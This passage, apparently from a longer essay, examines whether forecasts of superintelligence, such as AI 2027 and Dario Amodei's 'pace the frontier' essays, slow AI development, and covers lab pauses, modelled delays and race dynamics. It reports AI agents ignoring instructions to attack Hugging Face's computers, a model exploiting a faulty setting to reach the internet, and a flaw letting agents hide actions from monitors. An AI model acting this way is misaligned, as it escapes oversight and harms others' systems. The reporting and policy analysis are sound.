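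Critics objected that a frightening forecast could promote what it warned against. The AI researcher Saffron Huang argued that the authors had made a terrible outcome look unavoidable, which made it more likely. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, thought that stories like this were practically marketing for AI companies, because they make investors think AGI is imminent. The authors answered that they were predicting the outcome, not recommending it, and that people can't prepare for a danger if those who see it coming keep quiet. They have since published a plan for an international slowdown.

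Both sides could be right about different readers. Nobody has compared what officials or investors did after reading *AI 2027* with what similar people did without reading it. The second ending partly answers Huang by showing a decision that could change the outcome. But a published date for superintelligence that convinces cautious people is likely to convince others too.

AI 2027 predicted a superhuman AI programmer for March 2027. In early 2026 its authors graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that continued, the programmer would arrive around March 2028. The predicted pace was probably too fast, and the slower progress isn't evidence that the warning worked, because the leading companies didn't slow down in 2025.

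### Amodei's request for an extra year or two

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, including prominent AI researchers, but no leading laboratory responded by announcing a pause.

Calls to slow down had much more support from inside the industry in 2026. An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July. The same month, a large group of AI agents from OpenAI taking part in a security test attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly. He thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense because models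 were then too weak for researchers to learn much from extra time. He argued that now even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that he thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. This is the process behind Good's intelligence explosion. The second was the Hugging Face attack. It did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, equally willing to ignore its instructions, could take over computers across the whole internet.

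The attack alarmed Amodei because he expected the next agents to be much stronger. Someone who expected AI to stay at its present level could have treated the attack as an expensive software bug. The effect of the attack is therefore hard to separate from the effect of the forecast.

He asked for three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states such as China. Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman's reply: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He promised to admit evaluators too. The heads of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company also endorsed the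 proposal within two days, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

President Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump also said "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times saw the proposal as an attempt to hold back China. Later in September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that included outside auditing but set no limit on the speed of progress.

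Leading companies could also gain from a slowdown. Critics told Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, that a slowdown could entrench the largest laboratories just as many others were trying to catch up. In that case, belief in the danger would affect who controls AI as well as when it arrives.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, and would limit the pace of development. He still considered stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". The same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety improves. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender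 human control over the future.

### How long the delays were

OpenAI halted the training of its strongest models in September 2026, after a research model exploited a faulty setting to get some internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI tightened its security and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. An engineer with no opinion about the singularity might also have paused training after such an incident.

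Anthropic's delay is better evidence that a forecast can slow a company down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every leading company to observe a similar wait of 60 to 90 days.

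A six-week delay in training doesn't necessarily delay AGI by six weeks. Lifland (2026) used his group's model of AI progress to estimate the effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The last column of the table shows how much later AI would be able to automate nearly all white-collar work, except in the second row, which shows the estimated delay to dangerous capabilities in general.

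| Measure | Length | Estimated delay to advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in September | 11 days | No estimate |
| Anthropic's delay in pretraining | At least six weeks | 2 to 3 days |
| Anthropic's wait before using each new model | 14 days | About 4 weeks |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks his model somewhat underestimates the effect. A wait before using each new model has more effect because every model starts helping to build its successor later, and the lost time accumulates. The estimates assume that companies keep up the waits throughout the period when AI is speeding up AI research. The estimate for the legal wait also assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even then, the legal wait would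 provide less than half of the shortest extra time Amodei asked for.

These results come from a model, not from measurements. Lifland's group wants a far longer slowdown, so it has no reason to exaggerate what a short one achieves.

Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic delayed anything. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and moved to the next stage of its normal cycle. However, Anthropic had told prospective shareholders in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month to protect its models from theft. False statements to prospective shareholders carry legal risk, so it probably did postpone something. But a company about to sell shares has a commercial reason to stop competitors from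 stealing its main product, so it might have accepted some of the delay even without any fear of superintelligence.

Amodei has also said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. That delay is longer than any in the table, but postponing a model's release doesn't stop its developer from using it to build the next one.

### Whether rivals fill the gap

If one company slows down, a rival may reach AGI first. Suppose the leading company would get there in January 2030 and its closest rival in April. If the leader delays by a year, AGI still arrives in April, only three months later than it otherwise would have. A company can therefore delay AGI by no more than its lead unless its rivals slow down too.

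Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, one company can pause for a few months before its competitors catch up, and all the American companies together can pause for up to a year. A two-year pause would require China's cooperation or a larger lead. Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, partly for this reason. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years, so he considers an international agreement essential.

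The leader's behaviour can also change its rivals' pace. A rival might speed up if it sees a chance to overtake, or slow down if it has been learning from the leader's models. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will make other companies compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that staying near the front to set this example also drives other companies to race towards superintelligence.

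Companies or countries may hold back together if they all believe that racing is dangerous. The New Indian Express describes KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute's mathematical model of a race between a leader and a laggard. In one case the model covers, the leader pauses and the laggard rushes to catch up. There, the laggard stops rushing if it comes to believe that a catastrophe would do more damage, but not if its supply of chips falls.

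A simpler example shows how this could work. Suppose pausing along with the leader is worth 40 to a laggard, while rushing ahead gives it a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 100 and a 10% risk of catastrophe. If it thinks it would lose 50 in a catastrophe, rushing is worth 50 − 5 = 45, so it rushes. If it thinks it would lose 200, rushing is worth only 30, so it pauses. A chip shortage that cut its chance of winning to 25% would also make it pause here, so the reported result about chips must depend on other details of the model.

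A stronger belief in superintelligence can also make the race worse. If the laggard thinks the prize is worth 300, it will rush unless it expects the loss from a catastrophe to exceed 1,100. People who believe that AI will soon be very powerful tend to raise their estimates of both the prize and the danger. Trump's remark about winning refers only to the prize. Whether belief in the singularity speeds it up or delays it may depend less on how many officials expect it than on whether they think the winner could control it.

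Scientists have occasionally paused research together because of a shared prediction. In July 1974 a group led by the American biologist Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The group feared that someone might create a dangerous microbe, although no accident had happened. Researchers in several countries apparently complied for about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules. Few laboratories could do the work at the time, and none had hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

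An AI agreement would also be harder to check than an agreement on weapons. Amodei compares a limit on AI's self-improvement to the arms treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles, which satellites could count. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". It has decided to publish how well its models predict text so that others can follow its progress. It considers this measure the closest thing to an IQ score for the models.

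Evaluators inside the companies could check more. The safety organizations METR and Redwood Research did a pilot review at OpenAI and found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws in its current safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.
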